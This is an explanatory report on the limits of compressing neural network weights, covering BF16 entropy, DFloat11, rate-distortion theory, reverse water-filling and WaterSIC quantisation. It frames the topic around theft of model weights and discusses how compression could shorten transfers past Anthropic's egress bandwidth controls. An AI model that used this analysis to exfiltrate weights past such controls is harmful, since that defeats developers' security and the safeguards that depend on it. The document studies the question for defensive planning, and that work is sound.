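# How far neural network weights can be compressed, and whether information theory limits a thief

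## Model weights, compression ratios and why theft makes the limit matter

A neural network is a calculation with a very large number of adjustable constants, called weights. Most of the weights are arranged in matrices. At each layer, the network multiplies a list of incoming numbers by one of these matrices and passes the result to the next layer. A large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of one). Training starts with random weights and adjusts them a little at a time until the probabilities fit real text. The trained model's abilities depend almost entirely on the values of its weights. The program that carries out the multiplications is short by comparison, and a competent engineer could rewrite it, so someone who has the weights and enough hardware effectively has the model.

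Weight compression means storing a model's weights in fewer bits, mostly to save memory. Llama-3.1-405B, an open model from Meta with 405 billion weights, needs about 810 GB in its original format, while a standard server with eight 80 GB graphics processors (GPUs) has 640 GB. But a smaller file is also easier to steal, and companies that guard their weights have begun to rely on the file's size to make theft harder. Their security therefore depends partly on how far the weights can be compressed while the model stays useful.

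### From weights to file size

Recent large models mostly come in a 16-bit format, BFloat16 or BF16. One bit gives the sign, eight bits give an exponent and seven give a mantissa, and the number they stand for is

(−1)^sign × 2^(exponent − 127) × 1.mantissa

where the mantissa supplies the binary digits after the point. The weight 0.15625, for instance, is 1.25 × 2^(−3), so its exponent field holds 124 and its mantissa holds 0100000. The exponent places the weight in a range, here between 1/8 and 1/4, and the mantissa picks one of 128 steps within that range. An older 16-bit format, FP16, spends five bits on the exponent and ten on the mantissa, which buys finer steps and a narrower span of sizes.

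Among eight-bit formats, FP8 has either four exponent bits and three mantissa bits or five and two, while INT8 uses 256 evenly spaced integers and a scale factor. Four bits allow only sixteen different values, so groups of weights share a scale factor that stretches or shrinks those values to fit. The NVFP4 format stores sixteen weights at four bits each and adds one 8-bit scale factor for the group. That comes to 72 bits, or 4.5 bits per weight, so a "4-bit" model in this format is an eighth larger than it would be at exactly four bits per weight.

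In this report, "bits per weight" means the size of the compressed file in bits, including all overhead, divided by the number of weights in the original model. Using the original count matters when a method deletes weights. A file that keeps a twentieth of the weights at 16 bits each, plus a record of which ones, comes to a little over 0.8 bits per weight. The compressed size in bytes is the original number of weights times the bits per weight, divided by eight. The compression ratio is the original size divided by the compressed size.

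For a model with a trillion weights the arithmetic gives:

| Bits per weight | File size | Ratio to a 16-bit original | Ratio to a 4-bit original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 TB | 1 | – |
| 8 | 1 TB | 2 | – |
| 4 | 500 GB | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 250 GB | 8 | 2 |
| 1 | 125 GB | 16 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 12.5 GB | 160 | 40 |

A compression ratio means little unless the original format is known. The same 125 GB file represents sixteenfold compression if the original was 2,000 GB, but fourfold if it was 500 GB. The table is also only arithmetic, so it gives no reason to think that a model at 0.1 bits per weight would work.

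### What lossless coding gains

Compression is lossless if the original comes back exactly, as with a zip archive, and lossy if only an approximation comes back, as with a JPEG photograph. For lossless compression the limit follows from Shannon entropy, which is computable from the frequencies p(x) of the values in the file:

H = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

Entropy is the smallest average number of bits per value that any lossless code can reach when the values arrive independently with given frequencies. If four values occur with frequencies 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, a fixed-length code needs two bits for each. A code that uses one bit for the most common value, two for the next and three for each of the rare ones averages 1.75 bits, which equals the entropy. Entropy coding is lossless coding that gives common values short codes and rare values long ones. Huffman coding is the best-known method.

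Most of the exponent field in BF16 weights is redundant. Zhang, Sui and colleagues (2025), in *70% Size, 100% Accuracy*, measured the entropy of each field in a range of open models. The sign and mantissa bits were close to evenly distributed, so an entropy coder can save almost nothing there. The eight-bit exponent carried only about 2.6 bits of information, and only around 40 of its 256 possible values ever occurred. *ZipServ* (2026), which describes a system for running compressed models, reports similar exponent entropies of 2.57 to 2.74 bits for three models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, with the three most common exponents covering more than 67% of all weights. One sign bit, seven mantissa bits and 2.6 bits of exponent add up to 10.6 bits per weight instead of 16, a compression ratio of about 1.51. Lifar, Savkin and colleagues (2026), in *WaterSIC*, give a figure of about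 10.5 bits per weight for the Llama-3 family.

DFloat11, a format built by Zhang and colleagues, comes close to that figure. It Huffman-codes the exponents and leaves the signs and mantissas unchanged. It compressed Llama-3.1-405B from 811.71 GB to 551.22 GB, a ratio of 1.47, or 10.87 bits per weight. Across fifteen models, the results ranged from 10.87 to 11.49 bits per weight. The team decompressed each model and confirmed that every weight matched the original bit for bit. At 10.87 bits per weight, a trillion-weight model would shrink from 2 TB to about 1.36 TB.

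The 10.6-bit figure applies only to codes that treat the weights as independent draws from one distribution. A code that exploited dependence between weights could in principle use fewer bits. However, nearly eight of the 10.6 bits are sign and mantissa, which look random judging by their frequencies alone.

Many of those random bits hardly affect the model, though. Clearing the last mantissa bit changes a weight by less than one per cent. A lossless coder must still use a full bit to preserve that difference, which a lossy coder can discard.

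### Lossy compression and how to score it

Quantisation replaces each weight, or each group of weights, with an entry from a small set of values. The simplest form rounds every weight to the nearest point on an evenly spaced grid and stores the number of that point. Lifar and colleagues do this and then entropy-code the resulting integers. A coarser grid yields fewer distinct integers, which lowers the entropy and makes the file smaller. Post-training quantisation compresses a finished model with little or no further training. Quantisation-aware training holds the weights to low precision while the model trains, so that they can adapt to the rounding. Pruning sets weights to zero or removes whole parts of the network.

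These methods can be combined. *Deep Compression*, an early system for image-recognition networks, applied Huffman coding after quantisation and, according to Zhang and colleagues, gained roughly another 22%.

How much worse an approximate copy is than the original depends on how the damage is measured. Information theorists call the number of bits used per symbol the rate, and the chosen measure of damage the distortion. Three measures are very common for language models.

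- Log loss is the model's average surprise at real text: the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each token that actually came next, averaged over the text. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, with base-2 logarithms the bit. (These bits measure surprise and have nothing to do with the size of the file.)
- Perplexity is the exponential of the log loss in nats. Zhang and colleagues report a perplexity of 8.649 per word for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. That corresponds to a log loss of about 2.16 nats, and the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among between eight and nine equally likely words.
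- KL divergence compares two probability distributions directly. If the original model gives the next token probabilities p and the compressed copy gives q, it is Σ p log(p/q), which is zero only when the two agree on every token.

A compressed model can have the same perplexity as the original even when its predictions have changed considerably, because it may predict some words worse and others better. KL divergence measures this change. A lossless copy has zero KL divergence from the original and exactly the same perplexity.

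Researchers disagree about how much lossy compression harms a model even at 8 bits, where benchmark studies often report next to no loss. Zhang and colleagues object that the usual benchmarks are narrow. They point to LLM Arena, a site where people compare the answers of anonymous models, on which the 8-bit version of Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct scored 1277 for coding against 1293 for the 16-bit original. They also cite a small reasoning model whose average across mathematics, science and coding tests fell from 48.8% to 44.3% at 8 bits, although in that test the intermediate results of the calculation were rounded as well as the weights. The group is arguing for a lossless format and chose examples that support its case, but the examples do suggest that "no measurable loss" often means only no loss on the tests that were run. A difference of sixteen rating points might matter to a company serving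 paying customers, but it probably wouldn't matter to a thief.

### Theft and egress limits

Most of a developer's safeguards operate outside the model. Filters screen requests and answers, and staff watch for patterns of misuse. A thief who runs the weights on other machines avoids these safeguards. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), a report by the company that makes the Claude models, gives this as the reason for protecting weights, because stolen ones would allow the long, unmonitored exchanges that its safeguards exist to prevent, above all on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026) describes fear in Washington that foreign adversaries will try to steal the weights, "a valuable file of numbers".

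When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced more than a hundred security controls. Many were established practice elsewhere, such as requiring a second person to approve any access to the weights. A less usual one, which the company called experimental, was "preliminary egress bandwidth controls", which cap the flow of data out of the secure computing environments where the weights are kept. Because model weights make a very large file, a low enough cap means that copying them out takes a long time, and trying to do it faster creates unusual traffic that security systems can block. Anthropic expected eventually to set limits so low that getting the weights out undetected would be very difficult, even for an attacker who had otherwise significantly compromised its systems. In the announcement, Anthropic gave no rate and described the size of the weights only as "substantial".

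The control has stayed in place since. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic listed egress limits first among ten notable controls and was slightly more specific about size, writing that the limits make the theft of "multi-terabyte model weights" slower and easier to detect. A single 2 TB file would hold a trillion weights at 16 bits each, or two trillion at 8. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is, reports that the August edition still has egress limits among its ten controls and that the company redacted its caveats on six of the ten without identifying which six. Both editions exclude sophisticated insiders and the most capable state attackers from the threats the protections are meant to stop.

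Anthropic described egress limits from the start as a step towards airgapped networks, which have no outside connection. In May 2026 the company doubted that such networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October, according to an update to its Frontier Safety Roadmap, it had built prototype environments to test how much isolation would reduce productivity, and it planned to deploy inference systems (which run finished models) in isolated environments "in the near future". Even then, a model that serves customers has to send its answers out somehow, so the amount of data allowed to leave will still matter.

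Every such limit assumes a minimum size for a copy worth stealing. Transfer time is the file size divided by the permitted rate. If a defender sets the cap for a 2 TB file at 16 bits per weight, a copy compressed to 2 bits per weight would take an eighth of the expected time. A copy at 0.1 bits per weight would take 1/160 of it, if a copy that small could be of any use. Smaller transfers are also harder to tell from ordinary traffic. Lossless compression shrinks the file by a factor of only 1.5, so it has little effect on the calculation. Lossy compression could have a much larger effect, and a thief may accept more damage to the model than its developer would.

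The question is how few bits per weight a stolen copy can use and still be useful to the thief, and whether any theorem sets a minimum. Published estimates differ. Lifar and colleagues reviewed work on the best trade-off between a model's quality and the total bits used to store its weights, and found one estimate below 2 bits per weight and another slightly above 3. They also cite studies of how much a model can memorise, which gave about 2 and 3.6 bits per weight. For a trillion weights, these estimates range from under 250 GB to 450 GB, but the studies measured different things.

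There are four competing views of what sets the limit. The first is that it is already given by the rate-distortion function, the smallest number of bits per symbol needed to describe a random source to a given average accuracy, and that the best quantisers are only a fraction of a bit above it. The second is that if a model has learnt a certain number of bits of facts that nobody could otherwise guess, any file smaller than that must have lost some of them. The third, more practical view is that the limit is the point at which experiments show real models no longer work well under the best current compression methods. The fourth is that none of these limits constrains an attacker who retrains, since further training could turn a badly damaged copy, far smaller than the other views allow, back into a useful model.

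## Rate-distortion theory of lossy coding

Rate-distortion theory is the branch of information theory that covers lossy compression. Claude Shannon, who founded the field, sketched it at the end of *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948). A continuous quantity, such as a voltage, can take infinitely many values, so an exact record of it needs infinitely many binary digits. An exact record is not needed in practice, so Shannon asked how many digits a source requires if the copy only has to be good enough by some numerical standard. His *Coding Theorems for a Discrete Source With a Fidelity Criterion* (1959) contains the first full proof of the main theorem, according to the textbook chapter *Rate Distortion Theory* by Cover and Thomas (1991).

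For each level of distortion D that a user might accept, the theorem gives a rate R(D), in bits per symbol. No code can keep distortion within D using fewer bits per symbol than R(D), but codes exist that come arbitrarily close to it.

### Source, code and distortion

A source produces a block of n symbols X₁, …, Xₙ, each drawn independently from the same known probability distribution. The symbols might be letters, coin flips or real numbers. An encoder reads the whole block and outputs an index, a whole number from 1 to 2^(nR). Writing down the index takes nR bits, so R is the rate in bits per symbol. A decoder turns the index into a reconstruction X̂₁, …, X̂ₙ. The reconstruction depends only on the index, so there are at most 2^(nR) different reconstructions, and the list of them is called the codebook.

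A distortion function d(x, x̂) gives the penalty for reproducing x as x̂. For coin flips, d is usually 0 if x and x̂ agree and 1 if they differ, so the average distortion is the error rate. For real numbers, d is usually the squared error (x − x̂)². The distortion of a block is the average over its symbols, and D is the upper limit on the expected value of that average.

The last ingredient is mutual information, which measures how much one random quantity reveals about another:

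I(X; X̂) = Σ p(x, x̂) log₂ [p(x, x̂) / (p(x) p(x̂))] = H(X) − H(X | X̂)

H(X) is the entropy of the source, and H(X | X̂) is the entropy that remains, on average, once X̂ is known. The mutual information equals H(X) if the copy determines the original exactly, and zero if the copy is independent of the original.

Shannon's theorem is then

R(D) = min I(X; X̂), over all p(x̂ | x) for which the average of d(X, X̂) is at most D

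Here p(x̂ | x) is the probability of each possible reconstruction x̂ given the original symbol x. The minimum is over all choices of p(x̂ | x) that keep the average distortion at or below D, so R(D) is the least information about the original that such a reconstruction can retain. If the symbols come from a finite alphabet and D allows no errors, the reconstruction must equal the original, and R(0) is the entropy H(X), the limit for lossless coding. If D is large enough that using the same guess for every symbol keeps the average distortion within it, R(D) is zero.

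Polyanskiy and Wu (2023), in their textbook *Information Theory*, illustrate the theorem with a game. A player sees 100 fair coin flips, may write down 50 bits, and must later reproduce as many of the flips as possible. Writing down half the flips and guessing the rest gets 25 of the 100 wrong on average. For fair coin flips, the minimum number of bits per flip needed for an error rate of D is R(D) = 1 − h(D), where h(D) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability D. At half a bit per flip, a player can therefore get the error rate down to about 11% if the string of flips is long enough.

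Coding coin flips together can produce fewer errors than coding them separately, even when the flips are independent. Suppose three fair coin flips must be stored in one bit. Storing the first flip and guessing the other two gets one flip wrong on average, an error rate of 33%. Storing the majority result and reproducing all three flips as that result gets none wrong a quarter of the time and one wrong otherwise, an error rate of 25%. The second method works because each of the eight possible strings differs from either HHH or TTT in at most one flip. Longer blocks allow codebooks that cover the possible strings more evenly, and the limit at a third of a bit per flip is an error rate of about 17%.

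### Why no code does better

The impossibility half of the theorem, known as the converse, is surprisingly short. Let X stand for the entire block, W for the index and M for the number of values that the index can take. Polyanskiy and Wu give the proof as one chain:

log₂ M ≥ H(W) ≥ I(X; W) ≥ I(X; X̂) ≥ the minimum of I(X; X̂) at distortion D

An index with M possible values has at most log₂ M bits of entropy, and it cannot carry more information about the source than its own entropy. The decoder works from the index alone, so its reconstruction cannot carry more information about the source than the index does. The reconstruction meets the distortion limit by assumption, so its mutual information with the source is at least the minimum over all reconstructions that meet the limit.

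That gives a bound for the block. To get one per symbol, Cover and Thomas use the independence of the symbols, which makes the information about the block at least the sum of the information about the separate symbols. Because R(D) is convex, the average of R over several distortion levels is never less than R at the average distortion, so reproducing some symbols well and others badly doesn't save bits.

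The argument does not depend on how the encoder and decoder work, so it covers any combination of quantisation, pruning and entropy coding, as well as methods not yet invented. It also holds for blocks of any length.

### Why a random codebook is good enough

The other half, achievability, requires a code that reaches R(D). Shannon used a random code instead of designing one. The recipe p(x̂ | x) that attains the minimum determines how often each reconstruction symbol x̂ occurs. The encoder and decoder share a codebook of 2^(nR) strings whose symbols are drawn at random with those frequencies. To compress a block, the encoder searches the codebook for a string that matches the block as well as the recipe would, and sends that string's position.

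The only way this can fail is if no string in the codebook matches. For long blocks there are about 2^(nH(X̂)) strings with the right frequencies, of which about 2^(nH(X̂ | X)) match any given source block. A single random string therefore matches with probability of about 2^(−nI), where I is the mutual information I(X; X̂). The codebook has 2^(nR) strings, so the expected number of matches is 2^(n(R − I)), and the chance of finding none is roughly

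(1 − 2^(−nI))^(2^(nR)) ≤ exp(−2^(n(R − I)))

If R is even slightly larger than I, this goes to zero extremely fast as n grows. Since the average distortion over random codebooks is close to D, at least one codebook must do that well.

In the coin game, 50 bits can index 2^50 random strings of 100 flips. The string nearest to a given sequence differs from it in about 12 places on average, compared with the theoretical minimum of 11, but the encoder has to search about 10^15 strings to find it.

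### The Gaussian source

The best-known case is a source of Gaussian (bell-curve) numbers with mean zero and variance σ², under squared error. The calculation uses differential entropy, h(X) = −∫ f(x) log₂ f(x) dx, where f is the probability density. For a Gaussian it equals ½ log₂(2πeσ²), and no other distribution with the same variance has as much. For any reconstruction with average squared error at most D,

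I(X; X̂) = h(X) − h(X − X̂ | X̂) ≥ h(X) − h(X − X̂) ≥ ½ log₂(2πeσ²) − ½ log₂(2πeD) = ½ log₂(σ²/D)

The first equality holds because subtracting a known number from X does not change the uncertainty about X. The first inequality holds because ignoring X̂ cannot reduce the uncertainty about the error. The second inequality holds because an error with mean square D has at most the entropy of a Gaussian with variance D.

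One recipe turns every inequality into an equality. It makes the reconstruction Gaussian with variance σ² − D, and the error an independent Gaussian with variance D, so that the two add up to the original source. Hence

R(D) = ½ log₂(σ²/D) for D ≤ σ², and 0 for larger D

or, solved for the distortion, D = σ² × 2^(−2R). Each extra bit per symbol cuts the unavoidable squared error to a quarter.

| Bits per symbol | Smallest possible share of variance lost | Root-mean-square error as a share of σ |
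|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.0015% | 0.4% |
| 4 | 0.4% | 6.25% |
| 3 | 1.6% | 12.5% |
| 2 | 6.25% | 25% |
| 1 | 25% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 71% |
| 0.1 | 87% | 93% |

At 0.1 bits per symbol, the best possible code is hardly better than replacing every number with zero, which uses no bits and loses 100% of the variance. These percentages measure squared error in the symbols themselves, not how much a neural network's performance drops when its weights are off by that much.

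Cover and Thomas also reach the formula geometrically. A long block of n Gaussian numbers is a point in n-dimensional space, and it almost always lies inside or just outside a ball of radius √(nσ²). Each codebook entry covers a smaller ball of radius √(nD) around itself. Covering the large ball takes at least as many small balls as the ratio of their volumes, (σ²/D)^(n/2). The base-2 logarithm of that ratio, divided by n, is ½ log₂(σ²/D). The theorem also shows that, in high dimensions, small balls can cover nearly all of the large one with almost no waste.

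Rounding each number separately wastes bits. With one bit per number, the best quantiser records the sign and reconstructs the number as plus or minus 0.798σ, which leaves an error of 0.363σ² instead of the 0.25σ² in the table. A code at the limit would need only about 0.73 bits per number for the same error.

When numbers are finely quantised one at a time, how far the rate exceeds the theoretical minimum depends on whether lossless coding follows. For a Gaussian source, Polyanskiy and Wu put the excess at 0.72 bits per symbol if every rounded number gets a code of the same length. It falls to 0.255 bits with an evenly spaced grid and entropy coding, the combination that Lifar and colleagues apply to weights. This gap remains because separate rounding divides the space into cubes, and a cube has a larger average squared distance from its centre than a ball of the same volume. Closing it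 requires coding many numbers together, which at high rates saves at most 0.255 bits per symbol for any source with a smooth density. Polyanskiy and Wu give this limit as one reason why the simpler method is so popular in practice.

### Dividing bits among unequal components

Suppose now that the source consists of several independent Gaussian components with different variances, and we want to use as few bits as possible for a given total squared error. If component i has variance σᵢ² and is coded with error Dᵢ, the total number of bits is Σ ½ log₂(σᵢ²/Dᵢ). Allowing a little more error in component i saves bits at a rate proportional to 1/Dᵢ. At the optimum these rates must be equal, since otherwise moving some error from one component to another would reduce the number of bits. So every component should have the same error, θ.

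The exception is a component whose variance is already below θ. Replacing it with zero costs only its own variance, so it gets no bits. The complete rule is

Dᵢ = min(θ, σᵢ²), with ½ log₂(σᵢ²/θ) bits for each component whose variance exceeds θ and none for the others

Information theorists call this reverse water-filling. The variances are like columns of different heights standing in water of depth θ. The part of each column under water is lost, and the number of bits depends on how far the column rises above the surface.

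For two components with variances 4 and 1, a water level of 0.5 gives the stronger one ½ log₂ 8 = 1.5 bits and the weaker one ½ log₂ 2 = 0.5 bits, an average of 1 bit per component. Each then has an error of 0.5, whereas splitting the same two bits equally would leave errors of 1 and 0.25, an average of 0.625. At a water level of 2, the weaker component gets no bits because its variance is below the level.

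| Water level | Bits for variance 4 | Bits for variance 1 | Average distortion | Average distortion if the same bits are split equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.625 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.77 |

The weaker component gets no bits until the total budget exceeds one bit. With a small budget and many unequal components, the best code assigns no bits to most of them.

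If the Gaussian components are correlated, a rotation of the coordinates makes them independent, with the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix as their variances, and the rule then applies to the rotated components. If errors in some components matter more than errors in others, the encoder multiplies each component by the square root of its importance before dividing the bits. This weighting is how the rule carries over to the weights of a network.

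Gaussian sources are also successively refinable, which means that an encoder can describe them in stages without losing accuracy compared with a single code of the same total rate. It can describe the source at one bit per symbol, leaving an error of σ²/4, and later describe the remaining error at one more bit per symbol, reducing it to σ²/16, the same error a single two-bit code could achieve. Babaoglu, Chen and Khisti (2026), in *Multi-Bitwidth Quantization for LLMs Using Additive Codebooks*, prove that this also holds when the errors have unequal importance, with the water level falling at each stage.

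### Sources that are not Gaussian

For most sources nobody has a closed formula for R(D). Shannon already remarked in 1948 that exact rates were known in only a few very simple cases. But he also gave bounds on both sides, which for squared error and a source of variance σ² are

h(X) − ½ log₂(2πeD) ≤ R(D) ≤ ½ log₂(σ²/D)

The left side is the Shannon lower bound, which follows from the same chain of inequalities as the Gaussian formula but keeps the differential entropy of the actual source. The right side is the Gaussian rate. It is an upper bound because applying the Gaussian recipe for noisy copies to another source with the same variance produces copies that carry no more information than they would for a Gaussian source. Among all sources of a given variance, the Gaussian is therefore the hardest to compress under squared error.

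The gap between the two bounds is the KL divergence of the source's distribution from a Gaussian with the same variance. The gap is 0.255 bits for numbers spread evenly over an interval and 0.10 bits for the Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian. As D becomes small, the true rate approaches the lower bound, so a smooth, roughly bell-shaped source needs only slightly fewer bits than a Gaussian with the same variance.

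Other sources save a great deal. Consider one that is exactly zero nine times out of ten and otherwise Gaussian, with ten times the overall variance. Recording which symbols are non-zero costs 0.47 bits per symbol. To keep the overall error at 0.4% of the variance, the encoder then spends 4 bits on each of the non-zero tenth, or another 0.4 bits per symbol. The total is 0.87 bits, where a Gaussian source of the same variance would need 4. (The Shannon lower bound is useless here, because the differential entropy of such a source is minus infinity.)

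The rate ½ log₂(σ²/D) is therefore a lower bound only for a source whose symbols are Gaussian and independent. For any other source with the same variance, it is an upper bound on the rate required. Dependence between symbols also lowers the required rate, because a code can use some symbols to predict others. Variance alone therefore cannot show that a list of numbers is hard to compress. Babaoglu and colleagues found that the weights of language models have a broadly bell-shaped distribution with heavier tails than a Gaussian. This makes the formula a fair approximation, but it doesn't settle whether the weights depend on one another.

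### Assumptions behind the theorem

The theorem concerns a random source whose distribution both the encoder and the decoder know. R(D) is an average over everything the source might produce, but a trained network is one particular list of numbers, and a code may do much better than average on one particular block. *Rate Distortion For Model Compression* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2019) applies the theory to networks by assuming a distribution from which training draws the weights, but concedes that no such distribution exists in practice, because the weights are compressed only once. Andrey Kolmogorov's metric entropy uses no probabilities. It counts how many balls of a given radius are needed to cover a set of possibilities, so that every member has a good enough copy, but someone still has to specify the set.

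R(D) is also a limit for infinitely long blocks. *Fixed-length lossy compression in the finite blocklength regime* (2011) analyses the correction for a block of n symbols, which is roughly

R(n, D, ε) ≈ R(D) + √(V/n) × Q⁻¹(ε)

where ε is the accepted probability that a block exceeds the distortion limit, V measures how much the difficulty of the source varies from symbol to symbol, and Q⁻¹(ε) is the number of standard deviations that a normal variable exceeds with probability ε. *The Dispersion of the Gauss-Markov Source* (2018) extends the formula to a source in which each symbol depends on the one before. For independent Gaussian symbols and ε = 1%, the extra cost is about 0.24 bits per symbol at n = 100 and 0.002 bits at a million. Large networks have billions of weights, so length as such is hardly a problem for them. The codebook may be. The theory counts only the index and ignores the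 size of the codebook, on the grounds, as Gao and colleagues explain, that the two sides share it once and then use it for an endless series of blocks. For a single network, a codebook built specially for that network has to count as part of the file.

R(D) also depends on the choice of distortion measure. Squared error is popular largely because it is easy to work with. Cover and Thomas point out that shifting a speech recording slightly in time produces a large squared error, although a listener hears almost the same thing. Shannon's 1948 examples included an "intelligibility" criterion for speech, the share of words that a listener misinterprets. He had no formula for it but thought experiments could determine it. The standard theory also requires the total distortion to be the average of the distortions of individual symbols. Polyanskiy and Wu list this requirement, together with independence,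 among the weaknesses of the classical theory, and consider the assumptions especially doubtful for images.

The proof of achievability allows unlimited computation. At 2 bits per symbol, a block of 1,000 symbols needs a codebook of 2^2000 entries, or about 10^602, which no computer could store or search. Limited computing power can therefore keep real compressors above R(D), but the converse still holds because limiting computation cannot help a compressor get below R(D).

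Finally, the decoder has only the index and a codebook chosen without knowledge of the particular block. The proof of the converse uses this fact, because it requires that all information about the source reach the reconstruction through the index. If the decoder also has side information, meaning data correlated with the source, the bound on file size no longer holds in this form, and the file can be smaller by up to the amount of information that the side information gives about the source.

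## The view that rate-distortion theory already gives the limit

Turning Shannon's theorem into a limit on model compression requires choosing a probability distribution for the weights and a measure of the damage. The theory then gives a minimum file size. In 2026 Lifar and colleagues published WaterSIC, an algorithm that comes within about a quarter of a bit per weight of such a limit. If that result carries over to whole models, the best published compression is already close to the best possible, and a defender can plan on that basis.

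### First limits for neural networks

Gao and colleagues assumed that training draws a network's weights from a probability distribution. They measured damage by how far the compressed model's output is from the original's, so they did not count errors in the weights that leave the output unchanged.

For a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, they found the exact limit. Suppose the inputs are uncorrelated with variances λᵢ, and the weights are independent Gaussians with variances vᵢ. An error of mean square Dᵢ in weight i adds λᵢDᵢ to the squared error of the output. The smallest total number of bits for a given output error is then

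Σ ½ log₂(vᵢ/Dᵢ), with Dᵢ = min(vᵢ, μ/λᵢ)

where the permitted error determines μ. This is reverse water-filling, with each weight's importance set by the variance of its input. Gao and colleagues proved that no compressor can use fewer bits and that some compressor needs no more.

Deep networks were harder to analyse because the general form of the bound contains the joint differential entropy of all the weights, and the number of samples needed to estimate that entropy grows exponentially with the number of weights. Gao and colleagues therefore approximated each network by a linear function of its weights near their trained values, and used the result only as a guide. On small image classifiers, pruning and quantising according to each weight's effect on the output gave a lower loss than minimising the squared error in the weights.

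Isik, Weissman and No (2022), in *An Information-Theoretic Justification for Model Pruning*, objected to the Gaussian assumption. In four trained image networks, they found that a Laplace distribution fitted the weights better once they had divided each layer's weights by the layer's overall size. They also chose a different distortion, the average absolute error of these rescaled weights. Their reason was a theorem for fully connected networks: the change in the output is at most a constant times the sum of the layers' relative errors, even when every layer is compressed at once. If the average absolute size of a weight is 1/λ, the limit is

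R(D) = log₂(1/(λD)) bits per weight, for D ≤ 1/λ

so each extra bit halves the error. In the optimal reconstruction, a share λ²D² of the weights is exactly zero, which equals 2^(−2R). That share is 6% at 2 bits per weight, 25% at 1 bit and 87% at 0.1 bits. Under the Gaussian model with squared error, the optimal code sets a component to zero only if it matters too little to deserve any bits. Under the Laplace model, zeros appear even among equally important weights, so an optimal compressor has to prune, and at low rates it has to prune most of the network.

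Isik and colleagues derived a pruning algorithm from this. It removed 90% of the weights of ResNet-50, an image classifier, and left it with 73.95% accuracy on the ImageNet test. But they retrained the network between rounds of pruning, which their theorem doesn't cover.

### The limit for one layer of a language model

According to Lifar and colleagues, nobody had compared the quantisers used on language models with an information-theoretic limit before they did. They consider a single weight matrix W with a rows, one for each output, and n columns, one for each input. The layer receives a list of inputs X and outputs WX. Compression replaces W with Ŵ, which makes the output wrong by (W − Ŵ)X. The average squared error, divided by the number of weights, is

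D = (1/na) tr((W − Ŵ) Σ (W − Ŵ)ᵀ)

Here the matrix Σ = E[XXᵀ] measures how strongly each pair of inputs varies together, and the trace, tr, sums the errors of the a outputs. Engineers estimate Σ by running a sample of text, called calibration data, through the model.

Because of Σ, equally large errors in two weights can change the output by very different amounts. *Price of metric universality in vector quantization is at most 0.11 bit* (Harbuzova, Ordentlich and Polyanskiy, 2026) gives an extreme case in which the inputs always lie along one line. Each row of W then affects the output through a single number, and the encoder can use all the row's bits for that number. Inputs to language model layers partly resemble this case, since a few directions carry most of their variation.

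For the lower bound, Lifar and colleagues assume independent Gaussian weights with variance σ². They also let the decoder know Σ without counting the bits needed to send it. A real decoder doesn't know Σ, but the bound still holds because knowing Σ can't increase the minimum rate. The encoder can then rotate each row of W into the directions along which the inputs are uncorrelated. This leaves independent Gaussian components to encode, with variances σ²λ₁, …, σ²λₙ, where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of Σ. Reverse water-filling gives the smallest possible rate for encoding them.

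If the permitted error is so small that every component gets some bits, the bound simplifies to

D = σ² |Σ|^(1/n) 2^(−2R)

The determinant |Σ| is the product of the eigenvalues, so |Σ|^(1/n) is their geometric mean. For a code that ignores Σ, the arithmetic mean replaces the geometric mean. Using Σ saves more bits when the eigenvalues are more unequal. With eigenvalues 16 and 1, for example, the geometric mean is 4 and the arithmetic mean is 8.5, so using Σ saves ½ log₂(8.5/4) ≈ 0.54 bits per weight at the same error.

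Harbuzova and colleagues proved that a decoder can come near this bound without being told the right directions. Sending them would take an n × n matrix, which is about as large as W itself. For large n, a single codebook comes within 0.11 bits per weight of the water-filling bound for every possible Σ, at both high and low rates, as long as the encoder knows Σ. The proof relies on random codebooks and offers no practical way to build or search one, but it means that for Gaussian weights the water-filling bound is very nearly the true limit.

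### GPTQ's gap and how WaterSIC closes it

GPTQ, which Elias Frantar and colleagues introduced in 2023, is one of the most popular algorithms for quantising language models. It rounds a matrix column by column, adjusting the remaining columns to cancel part of the error.

Suppose a layer has two inputs, and the second equals 0.8 times the first plus an independent remainder. Rounding the second weight up by 0.1 changes the output by 0.1 times the second input. Lowering the first weight by 0.08 cancels the predictable part of that change and leaves 0.1 times the remainder. The damage from rounding a column therefore depends on how much its input varies beyond what the earlier inputs predict. Let ℓₖ² be this unpredictable variance for column k. (The ℓₖ are the diagonal entries of the triangular matrix L in the Cholesky decomposition Σ = LLᵀ.)

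GPTQ uses the same grid spacing for every column. If an entropy coder then compresses the resulting integers, the error at high rates is

D = (2πe/12) σ² × (arithmetic mean of the ℓₖ²) × 2^(−2R)

The product of all the ℓₖ² is |Σ|, so the limit contains their geometric mean. An arithmetic mean can exceed a geometric mean by any factor, so GPTQ can be arbitrarily far from the limit. For two inputs with equal variance and a correlation of 0.99, the ℓₖ² are in the ratio 1 to 0.02, and the equal spacing wastes 0.93 bits per weight, which grows without bound as the correlation approaches 1.

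WaterSIC follows the same procedure but makes the spacing of column k proportional to 1/ℓₖ. A column whose input is almost predictable from the others gets a coarse grid. In the two-input example, the second column's grid is seven times as coarse as the first's, so each of its weights takes 2.8 fewer bits. Every column now contributes the same error, and the geometric mean replaces the arithmetic one:

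D = (2πe/12) σ² |Σ|^(1/n) 2^(−2R)

The remaining factor, 2πe/12 or about 1.42, adds ½ log₂(2πe/12) ≈ 0.255 bits per weight. This is the usual overhead of rounding numbers one at a time, and it is the same for every Σ. The decoder also needs the spacings, but they take only one 16-bit number per column, which is negligible when a matrix has thousands of rows.

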